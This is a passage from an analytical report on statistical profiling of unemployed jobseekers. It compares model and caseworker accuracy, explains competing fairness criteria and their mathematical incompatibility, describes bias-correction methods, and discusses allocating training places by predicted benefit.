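The Swedish employment service compared its model with caseworkers, in a study summarised by Desiere and colleagues. The model found more of the people who became long-term unemployed, but it also produced many false alarms, and the total number of errors was about the same. Even this result is hard to interpret, because caseworkers already had access to the tool and may have copied its predictions. The service also helped some of the flagged people early, so if one of them found work quickly, the prediction may have been wrong or the help may have worked. Kern and colleagues cite the Swiss and Swedish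 studies as evidence that models predict much better than people, but the Swedish result does not support so strong a claim.

A German study avoided this problem because its caseworkers never saw the model's predictions. Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Re-Employment*, followed 1,158 people who became unemployed between August 2012 and January 2013. They compared three forecasts of whether each person would find a job within six months: the jobseeker's own, the caseworker's, and that of a random forest trained on people who had registered a year earlier. The model was right for 64.7% of people, the jobseekers for 63.0% and the caseworkers for 59.7%. The differences were not statistically significant with a sample of this size.

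Almost 80% of jobseekers expected to find work in time, but only 53% did. Caseworkers were less optimistic than the jobseekers or the model, so they missed the fewest of those who stayed unemployed, at 43%. When the researchers set the model's cut-off to miss the same share, it wrongly predicted unemployment for 28% of the people who found work, compared with nearly 40% for the caseworkers.

The jobseekers also knew things that the records did not contain. One rule predicted quick re-employment only when both the model and the jobseeker predicted it. This rule was right for 66.2% of people, although the researchers had no second sample to test it on. They recommend asking jobseekers for their own forecast and adding it to the model.

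Van Landeghem and colleagues compare the Flemish service's model with two simpler methods, a lottery and a rule that flags people with little education. Each method flags 33.8% of new jobseekers in Flanders as likely to be unemployed for more than six months. The lottery was correct in 50.2% of cases, the education rule in 58.0%, and the model in 66.0%. The chart's label does not make clear whether these are percentages of all jobseekers or only of those flagged. They are probably percentages of all jobseekers, since the OECD comparison gives the Flemish model an overall accuracy of 67%.

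In that case, the lottery's score implies that about 49% of jobseekers stayed unemployed for more than six months, and the numbers of errors follow from the scores:

| Per 100 jobseekers | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 17 | 17 | 33 |
| Education rule | 21 | 13 | 29 |
| Model | 25 | 9 | 25 |

The model improves on the lottery by about twice as much as the education rule does, though Van Landeghem and colleagues still call the improvement modest. For a service that now uses a rule, switching to the model would replace four wrongly flagged people per 100 jobseekers with four who need help.

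### When a higher score brings help

Models often give disadvantaged groups higher risk scores. Desiere and colleagues argue that this can be a form of positive discrimination if a high score gives people access to services that others do not get. A migrant whom employers reject because of her origin needs an early appointment more, and she might have to wait for one if the service adjusted the scores so that migrants and natives had the same average.

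German law partly supports this argument. Book III of the Social Code, which governs employment promotion, requires the employment service to improve women's position at work and help remove existing disadvantages. The service must support women at least in proportion to their share of the unemployed and to how strongly unemployment affects them compared with men. A model could help the service meet this duty if it gave women higher risk scores because they had more difficulty finding work, and the service offered places to people with high scores.

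This reasoning holds only where a high risk score leads to help. It is therefore strong for Flanders, even though the model there wrongly flags people of foreign origin as high risk more often. It fails for jobseekers at the lower end of AMAS.

Even where a high risk score brings help, errors harm some jobseekers. Desiere and colleagues note that models wrongly class people without a migration background as low risk more often than they do migrants. A native jobseeker who is heading for two years of unemployment may wait longer for a caseworker because people like him usually find work. He still waits longer even if, as supporters can reply, his group has better chances overall. Supporters also assume that the people at highest risk benefit from the help. Critics who want services to predict treatment effects dispute this.

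### Wrong predictions for a third of jobseekers

The Flemish and German models were wrong about roughly one person in three, and older American models were weak too. Van Landeghem and colleagues describe a measure for the American systems, (*y* − *x*)/(100 − *x*), where *x* is the percentage of all claimants who use up their benefits and *y* is the percentage who do so among the *x*% the model ranks highest. Random selection scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. In a 2007 evaluation of state models, the best scored about 0.25 and the worst less than 0.1. If 20% of a state's claimants use up their benefits, only 40% of the people ranked in the top fifth by a model scoring 0.25 do so.

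Some of these errors come from limited capacity. If 49 of every 100 Flemish jobseekers stay unemployed for more than six months and the service flags only 34, even a perfect model would miss about 15 of them, almost half of the Flemish model's 34 errors. A service worried about overlooking people in need can lower the cut-off, but this produces more false alarms.

Supporters' main reply is that the alternatives are wrong more often. The German caseworkers were wrong about 40% of people, and the Flemish lottery about half. This is a good reply when the service has to ration places anyway and a mistake means a later appointment, especially if a caseworker can correct it. It is weaker when the model is the reason for a restriction, as it would be for someone whom AMAS wrongly placed in group C.

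### Predictions in a crisis

Profiling models are trained on past data, so critics expect them to fail when the labour market changes suddenly. Kunaschk and Lang tested this with German records from the pandemic. They trained each model on people who had become unemployed two years earlier, as an employment service might have to do in practice. The share of newly unemployed people who stayed out of work for more than six months rose from 29% in 2018 to 41% in the first nine months of 2020. The best possible accuracy of their random forest model fell from 72.3% to 62.8%.

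Much of that fall reflects a rise in the share of people who stayed unemployed. In 2020 that share was 41%, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right for only about 59% of people, down from 71% in 2018. The area under the curve fell less, from 0.69 to 0.65. Even in 2020, the random forest ranked people slightly better than logistic regression had in the years before the pandemic.

The decline in performance varied by industry, however. Between spring 2018 and spring 2020, the area under the curve fell by about 0.10 for people who had last worked in construction or manufacturing, but by only 0.02 for those from the health sector. The researchers found no clear link between these declines and the rise in long-term unemployment in each industry, so an employment service could not easily have guessed where its model had become least reliable. They did not compare the models' forecasts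 with those of caseworkers, who had no experience of a pandemic either.

How much a crisis matters depends on how the employment service uses the scores. If it has 1,000 places and fills them from the top of the ranking, it needs only the order of the scores, which stayed mostly the same in Germany. If it uses a fixed cut-off, the level of the scores matters too. A model trained in a good year will tend to underestimate people's risk in a bad one, leaving many of them below the cut-off when more people need help. Flanders updates its model automatically, but KORA found that Ireland and Sweden had not updated theirs since developing them. Kunaschk and Lang also warn that predictions may have deteriorated more in countries such as France and the United States, where the first shock to employment was larger than in Germany.

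## The case for fairness criteria

Supporters of profiling mostly compare a model's total errors with those of caseworkers or a fixed rule. Other researchers also want to know who the errors affect. If migrants make up a third of jobseekers, a model that is right about two jobseekers in three can be right about 75% of natives but only 50% of migrants. These researchers argue that a service should check a model's results for each group before using it. The strictest version of this view holds that a model that fails stated criteria should not be used.

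Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, make the case for fairness criteria using records of 643,690 spells of unemployment in Germany, 15% of which lasted more than a year. They built several kinds of model and tried three rules for choosing whom to help: the 10% of cases with the highest risk scores, the top 25%, or the middle 50%. The models were about as accurate for women as for jobseekers overall, but less accurate for foreigners, especially foreign men. Under both high-risk rules, the models missed a larger share of the long-term unemployed among foreigners than among Germans. Under the middle 50% rule, which is much like Austria's plan, they missed a smaller share among foreigners. Overall accuracy figures don't reveal these differences, and Kern and colleagues call for rigorous audits before any such model is used.

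Achterhold and colleagues argue that a model should at least not widen existing differences between groups. They rebuilt the AMAS model for young people and tested it on about 200 jobseekers in Vienna. Women were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work, but the model was 19 points more likely to place them in group A, where they would get less help.

An audit needs a definition of fairness, and researchers have proposed several that can give opposite verdicts on the same model.

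### Equal shares

The definitions are easier to compare in symbols. Let *F* = 1 mean that the model flags a person as high risk, and *Y* = 1 that the person becomes long-term unemployed. *G* is the person's group, here migrants (*m*) or natives (*n*). P(*F* = 1 | *G* = *m*) is the share of migrants whom the model flags.

Statistical parity requires the same share of flags in each group:

P(*F* = 1 | *G* = *m*) = P(*F* = 1 | *G* = *n*)

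Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. If a flag leads to an early appointment, migrants and natives then have the same chance of getting one. The moral argument is that every group has an equal claim on a public service. The criterion also does not rely on recorded outcomes, which employers' discrimination may have shaped. Auditors often divide one group's share by the other's, and many treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, following American guidelines on hiring.

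Statistical parity works badly when groups differ in how much help they need. Suppose 400 of 1,000 migrants and 200 of 1,000 natives will become long-term unemployed, and the service can help 600 people. A perfect model would flag the 600 who will become long-term unemployed. Parity would require the service to flag 300 people in each group, overlooking 100 migrants who need help and flagging 100 natives who do not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject the criterion partly for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

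Requiring equal shares also doesn't constrain which members of a group get the flag. If a service has little data on migrants, it may choose well among natives and almost at random among migrants. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a malicious case, in which an organisation picks unqualified members of a minority to justify excluding the group later. An employment service could do this by giving course places to the migrants least likely to finish.

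Parity between two large groups can hide gaps within them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, which uses a search platform to match jobseekers with vacancies. Across about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings, men and women had nearly the same results overall. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the men's rate. Non-binary candidates reached shortlists at less than a third of the men's rate, although the data included only 285 of them.

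Conditional statistical parity compares only people who share some relevant characteristic *X*, such as education:

P(*F* = 1 | *G* = *m*, *X* = *x*) = P(*F* = 1 | *G* = *n*, *X* = *x*)

Kern and colleagues compared Germans and foreigners who both had a high school diploma. The reasoning is that a service may treat groups differently if a legitimate difference explains it, so a migrant with a diploma should have the same chance of help as a native with one.

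The result of a fairness audit depends heavily on which differences between jobseekers count as legitimate. A model that uses only work history will always pass if the auditor compares people with the same work history, even if migrants have gaps in their histories because employers rejected them.

### Equal errors

Hardt and colleagues proposed judging a model by its errors. Their equal opportunity criterion looks only at people who turn out to have a claim to the benefit. In lending, these are the people who would repay. When a flag brings help, they are the people who become long-term unemployed:

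P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *m*) = P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *n*)

One fairness criterion requires equal recall for migrants and natives, so that the model misses the same share of cases in each group. A migrant who will go two years without work is then as likely to get an early call as a native in the same position. Unlike statistical parity, this criterion allows a perfect model.

But it places no limit on false alarms, so a service that flagged everybody would pass. This matters most when a flag leads to a restriction, as it does at the boundary of group C in Austria. An auditor should compare false-alarm rates there instead.

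Equalized odds requires equal recall and also equal false-alarm rates:

P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *m*) = P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *n*)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give a reason for this second condition in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If migrants who soon find work get higher risk scores than natives who soon find work, those migrants have done nothing to deserve the higher scores. Hardt and colleagues also argue that, under equalized odds, a model can do no better for any group than for the group it predicts worst, so its developers have a reason to collect better data on that group.

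Both error criteria treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Achterhold and colleagues warn that young women's higher re-employment rate may partly reflect short-term jobs. A model could predict that outcome equally well for both sexes and still direct support away from women in insecure work. If a flagged person finds work because of a course, the audit counts the flag as a false alarm.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that such tests cannot reveal why a model treats groups differently. Their proof compares two situations, which could look like this in an employment service:

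- In one country, a measure of job-search difficulty works equally well for migrants and natives. The most accurate model adds points for being a migrant, because migrants stay unemployed more often. Removing those points achieves equalized odds.
- In another country, risk depends only on how well people speak the local language, and more migrants speak it badly. The most accurate model uses language skill alone. To achieve equalized odds, the service would have to subtract points for being a migrant.

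The scores, outcomes and group memberships can have the same statistical pattern in both countries. An auditor who sees only these three cannot tell whether the model penalises origin or measures language skill. To find out, the auditor has to know what the predictors mean and what causes long-term unemployment.

### Scores with the same meaning

Calibration concerns the risk score *S* before the service applies a cut-off. A given score should mean the same actual risk in every group:

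P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *m*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *n*) for every score *s*

Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version, in which this risk must also equal the score. Among people who score 0.6, 60% of migrants and 60% of natives should become long-term unemployed. If a score of 0.6 instead meant a 70% risk for migrants and a 50% risk for natives, a caseworker who knew this would have a reason to read the score differently depending on a person's origin.

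Calibrated scores can still be crude. In the example above, a service could give every migrant a score of 0.4 and every native 0.2. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.3 would flag every migrant and no natives. Discrimination by employers can also keep a group's high scores accurate, and calibration does not correct for it.

A related criterion, predictive parity, requires equal precision, meaning that the same share of flagged people in each group becomes long-term unemployed:

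P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = *m*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = *n*)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that calibrated scores can fail the test of equal precision across groups. Suppose everyone above the cut-off has a score of either 0.5 or 0.9. If 300 of 400 flagged migrants score 0.9, precision among migrants is 80%. If only 100 of 400 flagged natives score 0.9, precision among natives is 60%, although each score means the same for both groups.

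### Similar treatment of similar people

Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals instead of groups. Two people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of each decision:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between persons *x* and *y*, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each possible decision about *x*, and *D* measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. When the only decisions are to flag or not, *D* is the difference between two people's chances of being flagged. If the distance between two welders is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

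An ordinary cut-off breaks the rule that similar people should be treated similarly, because a welder who scores 0.31 may be certain to be flagged while one who scores 0.29 has no chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to be made by lottery, so a service could raise the chance of being flagged gradually with the score.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this approach with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. It also notes that the rule compares only similar people and that somebody has to define similarity, for example by deciding whether a nurse with a Serbian diploma is similar to one with an Austrian diploma. Dwork and colleagues want the measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose it. They would also allow adjustments for past disadvantage, much as some American colleges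 add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants.

Auditors usually use a simpler measure, consistency, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced. In the version that Kern and colleagues use, it is:

Consistency = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |*f*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ|

*N* is the number of people, and Σ is the sum over all of them. *f*ᵢ is 1 if the model flags person *i* and 0 otherwise, and *k*ᵢ is the share flagged among that person's neighbours, the five people with the most similar records. A flagged person with two flagged neighbours adds 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the sum. A result of 1 means everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours. In the German data, consistency was high when help went to the people at highest risk and considerably lower when it went to the middle half.

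A model that flags nobody has perfect consistency, because it treats each person the same as their nearest neighbours. Who counts as a neighbour also depends on what the records contain. If they show a two-year gap but not its cause, a migrant whom employers kept rejecting may have as her nearest neighbours people who spent two years travelling.

Treating similar people alike does not guarantee that groups are flagged at equal rates. Suppose 50% of migrants and 20% of natives have long gaps in their work history, that this is the only difference that matters, and that the distance between people with and without a gap is 0.5. The chance of a flag can then differ by up to 50 percentage points between people with and without a gap, and the share flagged can differ by up to (0.50 − 0.20) × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, between migrants and natives. Dwork and colleagues proved that, in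 general, the largest possible difference between two groups' rates equals the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the members of one group to make it match the other.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 migrants and 200 of 1,000 natives will become long-term unemployed. A model has 60% precision and 60% recall in both groups.

| | Migrants | Natives |
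|---|---|---|
| Become long-term unemployed | 400 | 200 |
| Find work sooner | 600 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Missed cases | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 160 | 80 |
| Precision | 240/400 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Recall | 240/400 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 160/600 = 26.7% | 80/800 = 10% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails statistical parity because it flags 40% of migrants but 20% of natives. It also fails equalized odds because, among people who would soon find work, it is more than twice as likely to flag a migrant as a native.

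The difference in false-alarm rates follows from arithmetic. In a group of *N* people, *p* is the share who become long-term unemployed. With long-term unemployment as the positive outcome, the true positive rate (TPR) is recall, the positive predictive value (PPV) is precision, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the false-alarm rate.

1. *Np* people become long-term unemployed, and the model flags *Np* × TPR of them.
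2. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. The number of false alarms is *Np* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. *N*(1 − *p*) people find work sooner. Dividing the false alarms by this number gives the false-alarm rate:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false-alarm rate is (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 26.7% for migrants and (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 10% for natives. Only *p* differs between the groups, so their false-alarm rates must differ too.

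Chouldechova used this identity to prove that when two groups have different rates of the outcome, a model with equal precision in both groups cannot also have both equal false-alarm rates and equal recall. The only exception is a model that produces no false alarms.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and likewise for people who do not. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the model predicts perfectly.

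Suppose migrants and natives have the same average score *u* among people who become long-term unemployed, and the same average score *w* among people who find work sooner. If a share *p* of a group becomes long-term unemployed, the group's average score is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and calibration requires this to equal *p*. This gives *w* = (2/3)(1 − *u*) for migrants, with *p* = 0.4, and *w* = (1/4)(1 − *u*) for natives, with *p* = 0.2. Both equations can hold only if *u* = 1 and *w* = 0, which means that everyone who becomes long-term unemployed scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

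Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. Their theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a service that returned to caseworkers' estimates would face the same limit.

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's defenders answered that its scores were calibrated and its precision was equal for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

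The theorems do not determine which criterion a service should give up. That depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova analysed a simple policy in which a high-risk rating brings a stricter penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between groups in average penalty equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false-alarm rates. If a flag in the example above brought 12 compulsory appointments, migrants who would soon have found work would attend an average of 3.2, and natives in the same position would attend 1.2. If a flag instead brought the offer of a voluntary course, the same difference in false-alarm rates would favour migrants.

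Achterhold and colleagues use error rates to judge whether predictions are fair, and the share of each group that gets help to judge whether decisions are just. Kern and colleagues similarly suggest that developers aim for accurate predictions in every group, and that the employment service deal with unequal shares when it allocates support. A German service could then give women extra places to meet its legal duty to support them, without altering their risk scores. But separating predictions from decisions does not remove the conflict between criteria that apply to the predictions themselves.

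### How the correction methods work

Once a service has chosen a criterion, developers can correct a model before, during or after fitting.

**Reweighing the training data.** This method changes how much each past case counts. Kamiran and Calders describe it along with some alternatives, such as removing the protected attribute, changing some recorded outcomes, or repeating and dropping records. For each combination of group and outcome, developers calculate a weight:

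Weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) / actual share with both

The numerator is the share one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated. Achterhold and colleagues calculated these weights for their young jobseekers, of whom 40.3% were women and 34% found work:

| | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who found work | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.846 |
| Women who did not | 0.266 | 0.241 | 1.104 |
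| Men who found work | 0.203 | 0.177 | 1.147 |
| Men who did not | 0.394 | 0.420 | 0.938 |

Before weighting, about 40% of the women and 30% of the men had found work. The weighted share is 34% for both. A model fitted to the weighted records is less likely to link gender with success, so its predictions should move towards statistical parity. They may not reach it, because women and men can still differ in other predictors. The developers need to know each person's gender to calculate the weights, but the service does not need it later unless the model also uses gender as a predictor.

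**Learning a representation that hides the group.** Zemel and colleagues replace each person's record with a set of probabilities that show how closely the person resembles several artificial profiles, called prototypes. The probability of prototype *k* for person *x* is:

P(*k* | *x*) = e^−*d*(*x*, *v*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^−*d*(*x*, *v*ⱼ)

Here *v*ₖ is the description of prototype *k*, *d* is the distance between the person and a prototype, and the sum covers all prototypes. A jobseeker at distances of 1 and 2 from two prototypes gets probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the model gives the prototypes risks of 0.6 and 0.2, her risk score is 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.49.

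A computer adjusts the prototypes and their risks to make the following total as small as possible:

*L* = *A*_z × *L*_z + *A*_x × *L*_x + *A*_y × *L*_y

*L*_z measures how differently the two groups are spread across the prototypes, *L*_x measures how much information about each person is lost, and *L*_y measures how wrong the predictions are. The developers choose the three weights *A*. Achterhold and colleagues used five prototypes and weights of 2 for *L*_z, 0.1 for *L*_x and 1 for *L*_y.

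If migrants and natives are spread across the prototypes in the same way, the service can infer almost nothing about a person's group from their probabilities, and the average risk score is the same in both groups. Zemel and colleagues' full version measures distance differently for each group, so the service has to know a jobseeker's group to score them. Using one measure of distance for everyone removes that requirement.

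The method targets statistical parity, but later versions can target other criteria. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) train one model to produce the representation and a second to guess people's group from it. The first model learns to make this guess difficult. Developers can target equal opportunity or equalized odds instead by changing the information the second model guesses from.

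**Constraining the model during fitting.** Achterhold and colleagues also tested a logistic regression with a limit on the link between the protected attribute and the sum of each person's weighted characteristics. The limit applies to the covariance:

|(1/*N*) × Σ (*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*) × *t*ᵢ| ≤ *c*

Here *g*ᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, *ḡ* is the share of women, *t*ᵢ is the person's sum, and *c* is the limit. If *c* is zero, women and men must have the same average sum. The computer then searches for the most accurate weights that meet this condition.

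Two groups can have the same average but different shares above a cut-off. Suppose half the men have a sum of 1 and half have −1, while three-quarters of the women have a sum of 1 and a quarter have −3. Both groups average 0, but 50% of the men and 75% of the women are above 0. As with reweighing, developers need the protected attribute to fit the model, but the service needs it afterwards only if it is a predictor.

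**Adjusting decisions by group.** Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust how the service uses its scores. For equal opportunity, the service gives each group its own cut-off, chosen so that recall is the same across groups. If the service uses a cut-off of 0.4 and finds 70% of the long-term unemployed among natives but only 50% among migrants, it can lower the migrants' cut-off until it finds 70% of the long-term unemployed in both groups.

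Equalized odds may require a lottery, because separate cut-offs for each group often cannot equalize both recall and false-alarm rates. In the worked example, both groups have a recall of 60%, but the false-alarm rate is 26.7% for migrants and 10% for natives. The service could raise the natives' rate by choosing people at random, removing the flags of about 27 of the 200 flagged natives and flagging 160 of the other 800. It would still correctly flag 120 natives, but false alarms would rise from 80 to 213. Precision among natives would drop from 60% to 36%, and no migrant would be better off. With full scores instead of simple flags, the service can limit the lottery to people in the middle of the range, but it still cannot do better for natives than it does for migrants.

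Adjusting decisions works even when the service cannot retrain the model, for instance because a vendor owns it. But the service has to know each jobseeker's group when it decides, and two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their gender or origin.

| Method | Usual target | Needs the protected attribute in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Statistical parity | Only if it is a predictor |
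| Hidden-group representation | Statistical parity; others in later versions | Yes, in Zemel and colleagues' full version |
| Constrained fitting | Statistical parity | Only if it is a predictor |
| Adjusting decisions by group | Equal opportunity or equalized odds | Yes |

Achterhold and colleagues applied all four methods to a newly fitted model, and each method narrowed the gaps between women and men. Kern and colleagues doubt that separate cut-offs or similar technical fixes are enough, because these do not distinguish between the causes of a group's higher risk. Childcare shortages and employers' prejudice can produce the same gap in scores, but jobseekers need different help in each case.

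### Auditing the whole process

An audit of the model alone can miss unfairness elsewhere in the service. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell divided the path from an employer's vacancy to a hiring decision into seven stages. Staff chose search terms and picked a shortlist from the profiles the platform returned. They kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for leaving people out. The agency also did not know how the platform ranked candidates, because the vendor had not disclosed the method.

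Some groups may never reach the stage that an auditor measures. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the agency's data, so a comparison of shortlisting rates by age could not have detected their absence. Gender was missing from 24% of the records, which makes any comparison between men and women less certain.

Results also change after a system goes into use. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year would have been misleading about the other. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring.

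After a profiling model scores jobseekers, someone assigns them to programmes. Fair scores do not guarantee fair results, and can even leave a wider gap in employment. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) applies fairness requirements directly to the assignment of Swiss jobseekers to programmes, and notes that systematic research on this question is still limited.

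## The case for judging by benefit

Fairness criteria for predictions compare flags, scores or errors across groups. A model can meet such a criterion and still leave jobseekers no better off, because the course a flagged jobseeker is sent on may not help. Some researchers therefore judge a service by its results. They think it should estimate what a programme would do for each person, as well as that person's risk of staying unemployed. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, point out that the same risk score can support opposite policies, since one service may offer training to the people at highest risk and another may deny it to them as hopeless cases.

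### Three jobseekers and one training place

Suppose a service has one training place and three candidates. Training would reduce the risk of long-term unemployment from 80% to 75% for Ana, from 50% to 30% for Ben, and from 20% to 18% for Clara.

Each of them has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with the training and *Y*(0) without it, so the treatment effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because Ana either takes the course or does not. A service can at best estimate the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics *x*:

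τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

Here E stands for the average. If *Y* is 1 for long-term unemployment and 0 otherwise, τ is −0.05 for people like Ana, −0.20 for people like Ben and −0.02 for people like Clara.

| | Risk without training | Risk with training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Clara | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

Ana and Ben are candidates for one training place. Ana has the higher risk of long-term unemployment, so a highest-risk rule gives her the place. Training 100 people like her would prevent 5 cases of long-term unemployment, while training 100 people like Ben would prevent 20, so a largest-gain rule gives it to Ben. A third rule gives extra weight to the worst-off by multiplying each person's gain by a number that rises with their risk. If Ana's gain counts twice as much as Ben's, Ben still gets the place,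 by 20 to 10. Ana gets it only if her gain counts more than four times as much as his. With two places, all three rules would choose both of them.

Austria's plan to concentrate programmes on its middle group would probably have favoured Ben too. But it would have chosen him because his prospects were middling, even if the course did nothing for him.

### Fair predictions and just decisions

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From Fair Predictions to Just Decisions?*, distinguish the fairness of a model's predictions from the justice of the rule that turns them into decisions. Arguments about these rules often confuse the two. If a service had a good reason to help the people at highest risk first but used a model that underestimated women's risk, its rule would be just but its predictions unfair. A philosophical paper, *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative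 fairness*, makes a similar distinction and argues that it resolves some of the paradoxes in the debate.

Kuppler and colleagues propose a standard for predictions called error fairness, under which errors must not depend systematically on any characteristic of the person. This goes further than comparing men with women or migrants with natives. A model that regularly underestimated the risk of left-handed people would also be unfair, because jobseekers cannot take their claim to another employment service. Nobody can confirm that a model fully meets the standard, since records never contain every characteristic, but an auditor can test how much of the variation in errors the recorded characteristics explain.

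For decisions, they offer a choice of principles. Four possible rules for the training place have different moral grounds:

| Principle | Rule | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Highest risk first | Ana |
| Efficiency | Largest gain first | Ben |
| Priority | Gains count for more when the person is worse off | Ana or Ben, depending on the weight |
| Equal chances | Lottery | Each has a one-in-three chance |

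The need and priority rules both favour the worst-off, but only the priority rule takes account of how much the training would help. Under the need rule, Ana would get the place even if her gain were zero. The lottery treats all three claims as equal. It would reduce the winner's risk by 9 points on average, compared with 20 if Ben got the place.

Kuppler and colleagues leave the choice of principle for employment services to debate among the service, politicians and the people affected, and they allow for combinations. Körtner and Bonoli describe one combination, in which a service first identifies the people most in need and then gives them the programmes that would benefit them. To use any rule based on gains, however, a service has to know what those gains are.

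### Estimating effects from past records

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who attends, is the most reliable way to estimate an effect. Services seldom run one, so researchers use administrative records of earlier jobseekers. They cannot simply compare people who attended a course with people who did not, because caseworkers choose whom to send. A common method has four steps:

1. Predict each person's outcome with the programme, using the records of similar people who attended.
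2. Predict each person's chance of attending.
3. Use the actual outcomes of those who attended to correct the predictions from step 1.
4. Relate the corrected figures to people's characteristics, which gives an estimate for each kind of jobseeker.

The correction in step 3 is:

Γ = *ŷ*(*x*) + *D* × (*Y* − *ŷ*(*x*)) / *ê*(*x*)

*ŷ*(*x*) is the predicted outcome with the programme, *Y* is the actual outcome, *D* is 1 if the person attended and 0 if not, and *ê*(*x*) is the predicted chance of attending. Suppose a model predicts 10 months of employment for 100 similar people if they attend. Each has a 25% chance of attending, and the 25 who attend average 12 months. Their average corrected figure is 10 + (12 − 10)/0.25 = 18, and the other 75 stay at 10. The average for all 100 is then 12, so the correction has removed the error. Researchers repeat the calculation for the outcome without the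 programme and subtract that result from the first. The average is correct if either the predicted outcomes or the predicted chances of attending are correct.

The method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both assignment and outcome. Suppose caseworkers send the keenest jobseekers on a course, and the records do not show who is keen. These people would have found work sooner anyway, so the course looks better than it is. In symbols, the assumption is *Y*(*k*) ⊥ *D* | *X*, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics *X*, the programme *D* they attended is unrelated to the outcome *Y*(*k*) they would have had under any programme *k*. The method also requires overlap, meaning every kind of person has some chance of attending and some chance of not attending.

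Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, encountered both problems in Flanders. They dropped intensive counselling from their study because a placebo test, which looks for an apparent effect where there should be none, suggested that the participants differed in unrecorded ways. They dropped Dutch courses because almost all attendees were foreigners with limited Dutch, which left too few similar people for comparison. The test showed no sign of bias for the three programmes they kept. Over 30 months, short vocational training increased employment by an average of 3.4 months and longer vocational training increased it by one month. Orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation, reduced it by 1.4 months.

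Some of these losses come from the lock-in effect, in which people look for work less while they attend a programme. Whether a programme appears to help or harm can therefore depend on when its effect is measured. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024) estimates that some Swiss programmes reduced employment in the first year and raised it in the third. A service that measured gains at twelve months would steer people away from these programmes.

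### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, turned the priority principle into a formula. Ordinary outcome-based matching assigns people to programmes so that the total of their predicted outcomes is as high as possible. Körtner and Bach instead maximise:

Σ *µ*^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

Here *µ* is the number of months the model predicts a person would work under their assigned option, and Σ is the sum over everyone. The policymaker chooses ε, which measures aversion to inequality. If ε is 0, the formula is the ordinary total. If ε is 1, it becomes the sum of the logarithms of *µ*.

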